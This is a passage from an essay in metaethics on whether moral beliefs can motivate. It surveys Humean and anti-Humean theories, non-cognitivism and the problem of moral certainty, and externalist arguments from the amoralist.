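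These considerations give the Humean theory only a slight initial advantage. An ape that comforts another ape shows that some helping needs no moral beliefs, but not that people who have moral beliefs are never moved by them in some further way. And parsimony favours the simpler theory only if that theory explains the cases equally well. Sinhababu accepts this, and he treats the proposed counterexamples as challenges to the theory's power to explain. His second principle is particularly vulnerable to them, because one clear case of a person reasoning from beliefs alone to a new desire would refute it.

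## The case that beliefs can motivate

Anti-Humeans think that people often acquire new motives through their beliefs alone, but they disagree about how this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several views. Some philosophers hold that a moral belief motivates a person directly. Others hold that it produces a desire, and the two then motivate her together. Some virtue theorists claim only that a moral belief reliably motivates when it is part of a fuller understanding of the situation and of how to live. An objection to one of these views may not apply to the others.

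### Desires that begin with reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel calls desires "unmotivated" if they come over people and "motivated" if people reach them by deliberating. Hunger is unmotivated, while a hungry man's desire to walk to the bakery is motivated because he reached it by thinking about where to find food. A Humean can accept this distinction and add that every motivated desire stems from an unmotivated one, as this one stems from hunger, but Nagel denies that all of them do.

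Nagel's central case is prudence. Suppose a man does not want milk tonight but knows that he will want some at breakfast, so he buys a pint. On Nagel's view, the fact that he will want milk gives him a reason to buy it now, and recognizing this can be enough to motivate him. The Humean will object that the man must already care about his breakfast, or he would have stayed at home. Nagel agrees that the man has this desire, but thinks this follows trivially from the fact that the thought of breakfast moved him. The desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of his being moved, so its presence does not show that his motivation began with it.

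Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, complains that several eminent philosophers have relied on this passage, which he thinks does not support their conclusions. He points out that it is a conceptual truth that every son has, or has had, parents, yet nobody concludes that parents are only a logical condition of sons and play no part in producing them. Similarly, if acting on a belief about breakfast entails having a desire about breakfast, this may be because an act counts as acting on such a belief only if a desire helped to cause it.

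Pigden himself doubts the entailment. He thinks a desire for something underlies a broad disposition to pursue it by whatever means one believes will work. A man could conceivably buy milk because he believed it would improve his breakfast, yet have no tendency to do anything else he believed would improve it. Pigden says this would be psychologically weird but not contradictory. So motivation by belief alone is conceivable, though it may never happen.

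This is a good answer to anyone who takes Nagel to have proved that the desire plays no part in motivating us. On a strict reading of the passage, though, Nagel claims only that nothing *follows* about the desire's role. That blocks the inference from "a desire is always present" to "motivation always starts with desire". Pigden considers this weaker reading and replies that Nagel needs more, because he wants to show that callous people are making a mistake. That seems right, and it means Nagel has to rely on the cases themselves.

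Smith responds to the prudence case by saying that the man has a normative reason to prepare for tomorrow but not a motivating one. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, finds this puzzling. Smith's normative reasons are facts about what would be desirable, but the man's trip makes sense in light of his beliefs even if he is wrong about what he will want. For Gibbons, a desire and a means-end belief count as a motivating reason because they make an act reasonable from the agent's point of view. If beliefs can make an act reasonable in this way without a desire, they can be motivating reasons too.

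Gibbons then turns to a simpler transition, from believing that one ought to do something to doing it, and he limits the "ought" to what one thinks reason requires. He argues that believing it is raining makes it reasonable to take an umbrella only given other states of mind, such as a wish to stay dry, but that believing one ought to act makes acting reasonable without any such addition. If a woman thinks it would be irrational not to have a lump examined, it would be odd to say that going to the doctor makes sense only if she also wants to be rational.

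This is plausible as a claim about what is reasonable, which is how Gibbons understands the Humean theory. But Sinhababu's version is about what human minds can do. A transition might be reasonable even if people make it only with the help of a desire.

### What the virtuous person sees

John McDowell took up Nagel's point in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978). He argued that when someone acts on her view of the facts, people credit her with a suitable desire simply because they take her to have acted for that reason, and that the desire isn't an extra part of the reason that a fuller account would have to include. McDowell was arguing against Philippa Foot, who had also endorsed Nagel's argument. Pigden reports that the paper helped persuade her to give up the position for which Smith lists her as an externalist.

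McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gives a fuller account of what a virtuous person sees. His example is someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. McDowell accepts that the core of the explanation is her concern for her friends together with her belief that this friend needs comforting, which make her act intelligible. But she could also have helped her friend while thinking that she ought to be somewhere else. If she acted out of virtue, the explanation must also say why this concern prevailed over her others. McDowell answers that she saw her friend's trouble as the *salient* fact about the situation. To see a fact as salient in his sense is to see it as a reason that silences competing considerations. The party then gives her no reason to leave, not even a weak one to be outweighed.

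McDowell uses the idea of silencing to explain Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence. A continent person does the right thing after overcoming an inclination to do something else. A courageous person values her life, but when courage requires her to stay, she does not see the danger as a reason to run. McDowell thinks that nobody could share this view of the situation and act differently, and that the view is therefore enough to explain the act. Bakhurst (2022) defends the idea in *Categorical Moral Requirements*.

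A Humean will want to divide the virtuous person's view into a neutral belief and a desire. McDowell asks which desire this would be. Concern for friends gives only the core explanation. A general desire to live well might do better, but he argues that nobody can write down its content. Any set of rules for living, however subtle, will sooner or later give an answer that seems wrong even to its author. Understanding what the virtuous person wants from life requires seeing how she responds to particular situations, so her desire cannot be identified separately from how she sees them.

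This may not refute the Humean. Nobody can write down a person's sense of humour either, but two people can understand a joke equally well and only one of them find it funny. They seem to differ in something other than their understanding, even if it resists definition. (McDowell could reply that the person who isn't amused hasn't really understood the joke.) Sinhababu's account also offers an explanation of salience. It holds that desires direct attention, so the friend's trouble stands out because the woman cares about her friend. McDowell considers a related suggestion, that people see situations in this way only because someone has brought them to care about certain things. He suspects that its appeal comes from excessive deference to science, but says he cannot deal with it properly there.

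The account also does not fit the famine donor well. She thought about the new boiler and was tempted by it, so the competing reason was not silenced for her. By McDowell's standards she is at best continent. He can say that she has an imperfect version of the virtuous person's view, but he still has to explain why ordinary people, whose view is nearly always imperfect, usually acquire some motivation when they form a moral belief.

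### One state with two roles, or belief without a separate desire

J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" in 1986 for a belief that is also a desire. If the donor's moral judgement is a besire, the judgement itself inclines her to give, without producing a separate desire. Smith objects that no state could have both directions of fit, but this objection works only if the state has the same content as a belief and as a desire.

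Little (1997), in *Virtue as knowledge*, argues that a single state could be like a belief in relation to one proposition and like a desire in relation to another. A donor's judgement that she ought to give, for example, could be like a belief in relation to *I ought to give* and like a desire in relation to *I give*. If she learns that the bank has lost her payment, and so that she has not given, the state persists and motivates her to go back to the bank. If she learns that the charity is a fraud, and so that she has no duty to give to it, the state disappears. Such a state is coherent, so Little's reply seems to meet the objection that no single state can be like both a belief and a desire.

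Jonathan Dancy denies that desire is an independent source of motivation. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he argues that two beliefs move a donor to give, one about how things are (people are starving) and one about how they would be if she gave (some of them would eat). She does want to give, but her wanting to give is just her being motivated by those beliefs, not part of what motivates her. Dancy calls this the pure theory, in contrast with Nagel's, which lets unmotivated desires such as hunger motivate independently.

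Pigden points out that Dancy promises no explicit argument for the pure theory in that book and relies on Nagel's passage instead. The theory's uniformity is attractive, but Sinhababu's theory is also uniform and has easier examples. Thirst, for instance, is hard to explain by beliefs alone, because reasoning neither produces it nor removes it.

T. M. Scanlon starts with ordinary desires. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he observes that someone who wants a thing typically keeps thinking of it favourably and finds her attention repeatedly drawn to considerations that seem to count for it. He calls this desire "in the directed-attention sense". If the donor has such a desire for a new boiler, the warm house and the lower bills keep striking her as reasons to buy one. A desire of this kind already includes seeing something as a reason, and Scanlon thinks that this is what motivates her.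 If he is right, the donor's moral motivation is much less exceptional than it looked, since even her wish for a boiler depends on what she takes to be a reason.

Scanlon also holds that people often act without having any desire of this kind. His example is a person who has to tell a friend bad news. The thought of doing so does not keep returning to her in a favourable light, but she sees a reason to do it and does it. As Sinhababu notes, this goes further than Nagel and McDowell, who agree that a desire accompanies every intentional act and deny only that it has to come first.

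### How it feels to act from duty

Scanlon's example draws on an older complaint, that doing one's duty does not feel like getting what one wants. J. G. Schurman wrote in 1894 that the feeling of obligation is simple and unanalysable, and that it arises when people recognise something as right. W. R. Sorley also thought that moral experience contains something besides pleasure and desire. More recently, John Searle has accused Humeans of failing to distinguish what people want to do from what they have to do whether they want to or not.

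Sinhababu accepts that there is something to explain. He describes a teacher who has promised to return his students' papers by morning. Just as the teacher sits down to mark them, his friends call on their way to a party. If his desire to keep promises is stronger than his desire to go out, that would explain why he stays, but not why the two options feel so different.

Suppose a teacher who has promised to return his students' papers is tempted by a party. The party seems exciting and the marking dreary, but he dreads facing his students without their papers. Dread and relief go with aversion, so Sinhababu suggests that the teacher stays at his desk because he is averse to breaking his promise. An anti-Humean could say that a belief about duty produces the same feelings. But both sides need aversions to explain why a man surrounded by bees moves his chair, and Sinhababu argues that using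 them here too is simpler than adding a special moral force.

Suppose instead that the teacher never considers going. The pull of the party is the stronger feeling, but keeping the promise seems simply necessary. Sinhababu explains that "obligation" is an abstract idea that calls up few images, and that reliable people rarely picture themselves letting others down. A strong desire can stay calm when nothing stirs it up. If someone offered Sinhababu's family $100 for him to jump from a fourth-storey window, he would refuse without picturing the fall, although his aversion to dying is very strong. People also feel this sense of constraint outside morality. A man with an expensive plane ticket for Thursday just feels that he can't go to Friday's party, without weighing it up.

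This theory can more easily explain why someone breaks bad news to a friend. She is averse to his distress, but she is also averse to his not knowing. When she says she has no desire to tell him, she is using "desire" in its everyday sense, which often excludes aversions. Scanlon's account doesn't explain as readily why acting on a reason should be unpleasant.

Scanlon has a harder case about the chair of a philosophy department, who sets his own interests aside when he makes official decisions. He treats them as irrelevant rather than as outweighed. Sinhababu attributes to him an aversion to letting his own interests decide, and adds that because the chair knows how strong this aversion is, he regards acting on those interests as impossible. Scanlon had anticipated this kind of answer and objected that a desire about one's desires is still just one more desire competing with the rest. Sinhababu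 replies that psychology needs to explain only the desire's power, not its authority.

That explains why the chair doesn't *weigh* his own interests, but not why he thinks they are irrelevant. A man who is terrified of heights may never weigh up climbing the church tower, because he knows he couldn't do it, but he doesn't think the view from the top is irrelevant. Sinhababu can say that the chair also *believes* his interests are irrelevant, and that this belief plays no part in moving him. In that case, the feelings don't refute the Humean theory, but they also don't show that the belief doesn't help motivate him.

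### Roberta and the textile workers

Stephen Darwall gave a more detailed example in *Impartial Reason* (1983). Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town, vaguely aware that poverty exists but seeing no connection between it and her own life. At university she watches a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from brown lung, earn very little and face violence from their employers when they try to unionise. The film shocks and dismays her. In the discussion afterwards, somebody proposes boycotting one company's goods, and Roberta decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets.

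Darwall allows that Roberta may now have a desire to help the workers, but he thinks it resulted from her becoming vividly aware of their suffering, which she takes as a reason to help. She need not have already had a general desire to relieve suffering and seen the film as an opportunity to act on it. He adds that someone with such a desire would have been disposed to think about suffering and look for ways to relieve it, and Roberta had done neither.

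Sinhababu replies that the details of Darwall's own example suggest Roberta was already averse to people's suffering. Such an aversion would explain why she was upset to discover how much suffering there was. If she had instead wanted to *relieve* suffering, she might have welcomed the chance, as someone who wants pizza welcomes the sight of one. An aversion can also go unnoticed for a long time. Sinhababu strongly desires that his mother come to no harm, but most days he doesn't think about it, because she is healthy, careful and lives somewhere safe. Roberta's sheltered upbringing could have kept her from noticing her aversion in the same way.

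He adds a second spectator, Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and is somewhat sadistic. Pinkerton sees the film, imagines the workers' lives just as vividly, and asks about a summer job as a strike-breaker. If the same images move two people in opposite directions, something else must explain the difference, and Sinhababu thinks it is their existing desires.

Pinkerton's case shows that vivid awareness isn't enough to produce Roberta's motive, but it doesn't show that the missing ingredient is a desire. Darwall had said that people's capacities for motivation include imagination and sensitivity as well as desires, and Roberta may have been sensitive in a way that Pinkerton wasn't. If "sensitive" means only that she was liable to be upset by vivid suffering and then to want to help, the two sides disagree about little more than a word. Their disagreement is substantive if an earlier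 aversion to suffering should have shown up in other ways, such as her minding when a classmate was bullied or an animal was hurt. Darwall doesn't say whether she did. Roberta is therefore not the clear counterexample that anti-Humeans need, and the Humean explanation of her motive is preferable mainly because it is simpler.

### The law student

In *Moral Realism* (2003), Russ Shafer-Landau describes a law student who works towards becoming a lawyer because she believes, mistakenly, that she wants to be one. If she has no such desire, her belief that she has it seems to be what motivates her.

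Humeans can look for a different desire to explain what the student does. Perhaps she wants to please her parents, or dreads being someone who gives up. They can also question whether she is mistaken about wanting to be a lawyer. On Smith's account, to desire something is to have a set of dispositions, and a student who reliably does what she thinks will make her a lawyer has the most important of them, though she may not like the work.

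The second reply has a drawback, because if steady effort is enough for desire, no example could show effort without desire. Sinhababu's richer account of desire gives the first reply some content. If passing her exams brought relief, and the relief was greatest when she telephoned home, she was probably trying not to disappoint somebody. If she felt nothing at any stage and had no other aim that her studies served, the belief would be the better explanation, though it isn't obvious that anyone gets through law school in that condition.

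### The argument from depression

Humeans have counterexamples of their own. Imagine that the donor becomes depressed. She still says that she ought to give, she can explain why, and she reproaches herself for not having done it, but the bank's form lies on the kitchen table and she feels no inclination to pick it up. In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker pointed to despair, apathy, illness and exhaustion as conditions in which people can remain unmoved by a good they still recognise. Smith used such cases in *The Moral Problem* to argue that moral belief and motivation are separable:

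1. The depressed donor still believes that she ought to give.
2. She has no motivation to give.
3. So the belief can exist without the motivation.
4. So the belief was not what moved her when she was well.

Smith needs only the first three steps to show that belief and desire are distinct existences. If step 3 is true, the agent's belief that she ought to give is not necessarily a besire, and if moral judgements are beliefs, unconditional internalism is false. Step 3 is compatible with Nagel's view, since one state can produce another in healthy people and fail to do so in ill ones. Scanlon can accept it by saying that depression stops people responding to what they see as reasons. Dancy can also accept it, because he holds that a belief can motivate in its own right without doing so on every occasion.

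Step 4 follows from step 3 only with a further assumption, for instance that whatever can be present without motivating is never what motivates. Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, argues that this kind of assumption would rule out desires too, because depressed people also lose the motivation to pursue things they want. The donor may still want to see her sister but not manage to ring her. If a Humean says that depression stops this desire from motivating her, an anti-Humean can say the same of her moral belief. If the Humean says instead that she no longer really wants to see her sister, the anti-Humean can say that she no longer fully believes she ought to give. Swartzer concludes that the most plausible Humean replies undermine the case against internalism. Depression therefore gives little support to the claim that beliefs cannot motivate, though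 it may still show that someone can hold a moral belief without being motivated to act on it.

Little's distinction between contents shows that one state could be directed at both *I ought to give* and *I give*, but it does not rule out a state directed only at the first. A defender of besires could say that the donor had a besire when she was well and now has a plain belief that she ought to give. This is consistent, but it means that her state of mind about her duty has changed in kind even though everything she says about it is the same.

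McDowell has to resist the argument earlier, at step 1. In *Virtue and Reason*, he follows Aristotle in saying that a person who fails to act well may in a way perceive what the virtuous person perceives, but that a contrary desire clouds her appreciation of it. A depressed person may have no contrary desire, so his reply has to allow that low mood can cloud her appreciation too. She would then no longer see the famine as she did when it moved her. McDowell also rules out Dancy's reply. In a note, he denies that an obstacle could merely stop the virtuous person's view from taking effect, and holds that any such obstacle prevents her from having that view.

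This reply can be tested only if something besides a lack of motivation can show that a person's view is clouded. Suppose the depressed donor worked for a relief agency. She might have become worse at noticing which families were hiding their hunger, or her descriptions of them might have grown flat and general. Either change would be evidence of clouding that was independent of her motivation. But if she noticed everything she used to notice and advised her colleagues as well as ever, yet was still unmoved, a testable version of the reply would be false. McDowell's own version would survive, because he defines salience partly by its connection with action, so her lack of motivation would itself prove that she no longer saw the families' hunger as salient. No evidence could then refute the reply, much as none could refute a Humean who credits Roberta with a hidden aversion and accepts no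 evidence against it.

In McDowell's defence, he is describing an ideal of virtue, not predicting how patients behave. He grants that a person can fail to act on the reason she judges best even when nothing clouds her judgment, and insists only that a virtuous person does not relate to reasons this way. The depressed donor is therefore not a counterexample to his account. But the account also doesn't guarantee that a moral belief will motivate someone who falls short of the ideal, as the donor presumably did even before she was ill.

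## The case that moral judgements are not beliefs

Non-cognitivists accept that beliefs alone motivate nobody, so they explain the donor's new motive by denying that her judgement that she ought to give is a belief. Their main argument, usually called the motivation argument, runs as follows.

1. *Internalism.* Necessarily, if the donor judges that she ought to give, she has some motivation to give.
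2. *The Humean theory.* Motivation to give requires a suitable desire, and whatever the donor believes, she could believe it and have no suitable desire.
3. So her judgement that she ought to give is not a belief.

This turns the contradiction in the moral problem against cognitivism, by using two of the three claims to reject the other.

If the argument is sound, moral motivation needs little further explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the non-cognitivist view, anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement is already motivated to some degree. On this view, when the donor decides that the money should go to her mother's care, her change of mind is a change in what she wants.

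### What the attitude might be

The argument concludes only that moral judgements are not beliefs, and non-cognitivists disagree about what these judgements are instead. Ayer held that they express feelings. Jesse Prinz's evidence that emotion plays a part in moral judgement fits this view, though beliefs that cause emotions could produce the same evidence. Charles Stevenson stressed that people also use moral language to change one another's attitudes. The donor and her brother can therefore disagree as two people do when they want to eat at different restaurants. R. M. Hare compared moral judgements to commands. On his view, when the donor judges that she ought to give, she prescribes to herself that she give.

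Later defenders of this view try to keep more of ordinary moral talk. Allan Gibbard holds that to judge that one ought, all things considered, to do something is to plan to do it. Simon Blackburn's "quasi-realism" is an attempt to show that even if moral judgements are attitudes, people can still properly speak of moral truth and moral mistakes.

Hybrid views hold that a moral judgement combines an attitude with a belief. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a simple version in *Metaethical Implications*. When a utilitarian judges that a vegetarian diet is right, she approves in general of acts that maximise happiness and believes that eating this way does so. This counts as non-cognitivism because the belief does not settle what it would take for the moral judgement to be true, since a Kantian who makes the same judgement expresses a different belief.

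A hybrid view can also make sense of the depressed donor. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a listless man may want to get some work done today without wanting to do any particular job. The donor could likewise still approve in general of acts that relieve suffering but have no desire to fill in the bank's form.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument is valid, but it depends on unconditional internalism, which the case of the depressed donor makes hard to accept. If internalism holds only for practically rational people, the conclusion no longer follows, for the reason Brink gave in discussing the moral problem.

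To restore the argument, step 2 would have to be changed to the claim that the donor could hold any belief, lack every suitable desire *and still be rational*. Hume would have agreed, but this is a claim about what reason requires, and the Humean theory of motivation is about which states move people. Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, accepts the theory but rejects Hume's view of reason. He argues that someone who believes she would want to give if her desires were fully coherent, but does not want to give, has a less coherent mind than she would have if she wanted to. If he is right, some beliefs make it irrational to lack a certain desire, and a cognitivist can accept the restricted form of internalism. Smith also remarks that internalism does little to decide between theories, because so many different ones are meant to capture it.

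Restricting internalism to psychologically normal people weakens the argument further. Perhaps no normal person can believe that a wasp is crawling up her sleeve without wanting it off, but we would still call her state of mind a belief.

### Pigden's charge

Pigden attacks the support for step 2. Hume's proof that reason is inert begins with a list of the kinds of belief, and the list omits beliefs about right and wrong. If moral judgements are beliefs, the list is incomplete. Leaving them out because they are *not* beliefs assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, which Pigden calls "flagrantly question-begging".

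The charge is fair against Hume's proof, and against anyone who generalises from beliefs about antibiotics. It does not apply to Smith's argument for the Humean theory, which starts from what it is to have a goal and lists no kinds of belief. But that argument concerns action, which Smith (2009), in *The motivation argument for non-cognitivism*, describes as the product of desires about how things are to be and beliefs about how to make them so. Pettit's objection to Smith showed that a further claim is needed about where *desires* come from.

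Pigden thinks that beliefs do produce desires without help from earlier desires. Suppose a man watching television learns that there is beer in the fridge, and now wants one. He wasn't indifferent to beer, or the news wouldn't have made him want one, but he may only have been disposed to want a beer on hearing that it was there, without already wanting one. Pigden denies that such a disposition is itself a desire, because it is not directed at any particular state of affairs.

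His grander example is geometry. Bertrand Russell began Euclid at eleven and found it "as dazzling as first love". Thomas Hobbes, at about forty, saw a copy open in a gentleman's library, refused to believe the theorem on the page, and worked back through the earlier proofs until he was convinced. Both men came away with new ambitions, such as Hobbes's ambition to square the circle, that were not means to anything they had wanted before.

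Sinhababu could accept these stories, since his principle restricts only reasoning. But then the donor might have acquired her desire in the same way, through a disposition to want to do whatever she comes to believe she ought to do, and her judgement can be an ordinary belief. This does not help internalists, because someone without the disposition could share her belief and feel no inclination to give.

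### Certainty, stability and importance

Smith also objects to the conclusion itself in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002). (MacAskill and colleagues found a version of the objection in a 1990 Swedish textbook by Lars Bergström.) Moral judgements vary in at least three ways: how certain people are of them, how stable they are when new information comes in, and how much importance people assign to what they are judging. Desires seem to vary only in strength and stability.

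Suppose the donor has promised her aunt that she will try the lamb stew on Sunday. She is 95 per cent sure that breaking this promise would be wrong, but only slightly wrong. She is also 50 per cent sure that eating meat is gravely wrong. A cognitivist can easily describe her state of mind as two beliefs, each held with its own degree of confidence and each about how wrong an act is.

If her judgements are desires, the strength of each desire could represent how important she thinks the matter is or how certain she is about it. If strength represents importance, her aversion to eating the stew is much stronger than her desire to keep the promise, but nothing represents the fact that she is only half sure about meat. If strength represents certainty, her desire to keep the promise is stronger, but nothing represents her view that meat is the more serious matter.

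Combining confidence and importance in a single number doesn't help. Suppose the small wrong has a weight of 2 and the grave one a weight of 100. Multiplying each weight by the donor's confidence gives 1.9 for the promise and 50 for the meat, which seems a sensible guide to how strongly she should be motivated. But a neighbour who is *certain* that eating meat is a wrong of weight 50 would have a desire of the same strength. Their desires would be equally strong even though the donor has a reason to read up on what sheep can feel and the neighbour regards the matter as closed.

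Stability cannot stand in for certainty either. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she has read, so she is certain but not stable. Someone else may start with low confidence that insects have rights and stay at that level as the evidence comes in, while her opinion becomes steadily harder to change.

The objection also applies to motivation, because how strongly it is rational to be moved depends on both certainty and importance. Smith concludes that non-cognitivists cannot explain even the desire-like side of moral judgement, which they were supposed to explain well.

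### Replies that add a second attitude

Desires about desires could add more structure. The importance of avoiding meat might be the strength of the desire that the donor wants to have, and her certainty might be how strongly she wants to have it. Smith finds this arbitrary, because the roles could be reversed. It also gives the wrong results, because desires that she merely wants to have do not move her. Her strong second-order desire about the promise would therefore always defeat her weaker one about meat, however grave she thought eating meat might be. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, sets out this objection before giving his own replies.

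*Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* (Sepielli 2012) takes the extra structure from work on the Frege–Geach problem. People can use moral words without expressing approval or disapproval. Someone can say "If eating meat is wrong, then so is buying it" without disapproving of either, so it is hard to see how the meaning of "wrong" could consist in disapproval. Mark Schroeder had suggested that to think an act wrong is to be *for* blaming people for it, where "being for" is a general attitude that inclines a person to do what she is for. To think the act not wrong is to be for *not* blaming them. The two judgements conflict because blaming people for an act is inconsistent with not blaming them for it.

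Sepielli separates certainty from importance by letting both parts vary in degree. The donor is strongly for blaming people slightly if they break small promises, and less strongly for blaming them severely if they eat meat.

Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, object that being for something is not much like being certain. A listless person may become less for praising charity work without becoming less sure that charity work is right. If a demon threatened someone's family unless he was for praising a practice, he might come to be for praising it without becoming more confident that it was right. People are also surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than they are of most moral claims, and this comparison is hard to understand if certainty about arithmetic is a degree of belief and moral certainty is a degree of something like desire.

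Another problem is that belief reaches a maximum at complete certainty, but however much someone wants a thing, she could want it more. Sepielli sets the maximum by analogy with probability, where a proposition that covers every possibility gets the value 1. The donor must then be fully for *blaming or not blaming* people who eat meat, and so more for this than for blaming them. Bykvist and Olson compare this to being more in favour of *being happy or not happy* than of being happy, which they reasonably find absurd.

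### Replies that add a belief

Lenman's main proposal explains the uncertainty in terms of beliefs. The donor imagines an improved version of herself who is, for example, clever and fully informed. Her certainty about the stew is her confidence that this improved self would want her to refuse it, and the importance of refusing is how strongly the improved self would want this. She is moved by her own present desire to act as the improved self would wish. The view remains non-cognitivist because she expresses a favourable attitude in calling that self "improved".

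Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, offers a similar account in terms of an ideal adviser. Each person's attitudes determine what sort of adviser counts as ideal for her, and that adviser need not be clever and well-informed. Ridge points out that knowing everything might make an adviser jaded.

That remark suggests the main objection, which is that the donor might be sure her clever, informed self would condemn the stew, but doubt whether cleverness and information are what make advice worth following. MacAskill and colleagues argue that Lenman's account captures her uncertainty about what the adviser would say, which is an empirical matter, but leaves out her uncertainty about whether the adviser is right. Lenman had suggested treating such doubts as doubts about whether the improved self would endorse its own authority, or would agree with other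 advisers she respects. But she could be certain that a smug adviser would endorse himself and still wonder whether to listen to him.

In 2003 Ridge replied that ordinary people may have no degrees of confidence about anything so fundamental. This is hard to believe, because many people who know a lot about farming are unsure whether an animal's suffering matters as much as a person's.

He later tried to fill the gap by making certainty depend partly on the strength of the person's desire to follow the adviser relative to her other desires. Bykvist and Olson (2009), in *Expressivism and Moral Certitude*, replied that if the donor fell in love, her other desires would become relatively weaker, and she would become less certain of all her moral judgements. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, accepts that this result is absurd and gives up the account.

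*Attitudinal ambivalence* proposes instead that conflicting attitudes towards the same thing can fill the role of moral uncertainty. But a man can be badly torn about having his old dog put down without doubting that it is right.

### Certainty as a willingness to bet

Ridge now thinks it was a mistake to look for certainty in the structure of a single attitude. On a common view, how confident someone is in an ordinary belief depends on what she would risk on being right, which is a fact about her whole pattern of choices. He argues that non-cognitivists can say the same about confidence in moral judgements. Frank Ramsey proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, they can be represented with two sets of numbers, one for how much she values each outcome and one for how probable she takes it to be, so that her choices maximise expected value.

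Whether she eats the stew depends on both how sure she is that eating meat is wrong and how much she thinks is at stake, so her choice doesn't separate the two. A better test would be to offer her a choice between two bets, one that pays £100 if eating meat is wrong and one that pays £100 if a fair coin lands heads. If she doesn't mind which she takes, she is about 50% sure that eating meat is wrong, however important she thinks the matter is.

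No bookmaker could settle the first bet, but that is a problem for cognitivists too. Non-cognitivists must also explain what she understands by "if eating meat is wrong", a phrase that doesn't express disapproval of eating meat, so the Frege–Geach problem returns. Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson (2020), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, argue that Ridge's new account faces severe difficulties that cognitivists avoid. Ridge himself grants that cognitivists have one advantage, because if moral judgements are beliefs, whatever explains degrees of confidence in other beliefs should also explain them in moral judgements. A non-cognitivist has to show that a desire-like state can have degrees of confidence at all.

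## The case that moral judgements need not motivate

The motivation argument relies on internalism as a premise, which externalists reject. They hold that the donor could have believed she ought to give without being at all motivated to do so.

Philippa Foot defended a bold version of this view in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972). Kant held that moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they apply to people regardless of what they want. A duty to help the starving applies even to people who don't care about them, whereas advice to take the early train applies only to a traveller who cares about arriving by noon. Foot noticed that etiquette is categorical in this sense too. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person still applies to a man who thinks it silly. Yet it is hard to see what reason he has to follow it if he cares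 nothing for etiquette. Foot suggested that morality works the same way. A callous man ought to give to famine relief, and he can agree that he ought to. But if giving would serve nothing he cares about, he has no reason to give, and he is not irrational to ignore the requirement.

Foot saw decent people as volunteers in a cause rather than conscripts. She answered the worry that this leaves morality dependent on people's moods with the example of the siege of Leningrad. The people who held out did not lose heart at the thought that only their own loyalty, which they might have lacked, kept the German army out of the city.

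Foot's comparison concerns reasons, so it does not refute internalism by itself. A non-cognitivist could agree that the callous man has no reason to give, and still insist that if he sincerely judged that he ought to, he would feel some inclination to do so. But Foot removes one ground for expecting that inclination. If thinking "I ought to give" differs from thinking "I have a reason to give", a person can ignore the first thought without going against his own view of what he has reason to do.

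### The amoralist

David Brink argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that we can imagine an amoralist, someone who sincerely judges that acts are right or wrong but is not moved at all. If the nature of moral judgement ruled out such a person, the idea of an amoralist would be contradictory, like the idea of a married bachelor. It doesn't seem contradictory, so internalism looks false.

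Zangwill (2006), in *The indifference argument*, calls this kind of appeal the master argument for externalism, and he relies on actual indifference as well as possible indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fairly ordinary case. An aid worker has helped the sick and poor for twenty years because she judged that she morally ought to. She then concludes that she has done enough, and her motivation goes, though she still judges that she ought to help them. She isn't depressed, and after two decades she presumably knows what "ought" means. (The case needs careful handling, because "I have done enough" can itself express the judgement that her duty is over. She has to mean something more like "enough for me".)

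Internalists can answer that anyone who claims to imagine an amoralist is only imagining someone who says "I ought to help" and then does nothing, which doesn't show that he meant it. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir constructed a case with this difficulty in mind in "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" (1999). Virginia is willing to risk her social position to help some politically persecuted strangers, and she confronts Patrick about helping too. Patrick agrees with her about what morality requires of him but does nothing. Further information about him suggests that he is consistently good at moral reasoning but cynical about acting on it.

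An externalist will say that Patrick knows what is right and doesn't care. An internalist may say that he has a motive too faint to notice, or that he doesn't mean what he says. Svavarsdóttir finds the internalist explanations less plausible, but her argument does not depend on that. As Wallace (2001) presents it, her argument is that anyone who excludes a hypothesis that is not obviously defective must justify doing so. Internalists exclude the externalist's explanation as incoherent before looking at any evidence about Patrick, and their only apparent justification is internalism itself.

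This is a weaker claim than Brink's. In a reply to critics, Svavarsdóttir (2001) allows that the best account of moral concepts might turn out to imply internalism, but she denies that internalism can serve as a test every account must pass. That seems right, and it is a particular problem for non-cognitivists, because the motivation argument uses internalism as such a test.

Robert Johnson tried to use the example against Svavarsdóttir. He expected Virginia to describe the injustice again in detail, as if Patrick had not yet accepted her verdict. If most people would react like this, perhaps they can't conceive of Patrick as having accepted it. Svavarsdóttir doubts that most people would, because many give up on people like Patrick. And if Virginia does persist, she may be hoping that the details will finally make him feel something.

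Skorupski (2001) accepts Patrick as a counterexample but thinks his position is somewhat strained. If Patrick neglects a duty, he is to blame. But nobody can reasonably blame a person for doing what he had most reason to do, so Patrick should conclude that he has most reason to help. That conclusion might still not move him, since beliefs about reasons also sometimes fail to motivate people. Or he could treat blame as merely a way of controlling others, but then it is doubtful that he understands what it is to be blameworthy. Svavarsdóttir questions whether the links between duty, blame and reasons hold as a matter of meaning. Someone might think that blaming people is never reasonable and still believe that they have duties. A person who rejects blame because she doubts free will seems to hold both views without being confused about what a duty is.

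### Moral words in inverted commas

The standard internalist reply comes from R. M. Hare, who suggested that amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. Suppose an unrepentant burglar who wants a shorter sentence tells the judge that he knows what he did was wrong. On this view, he means that other people call it "wrong".

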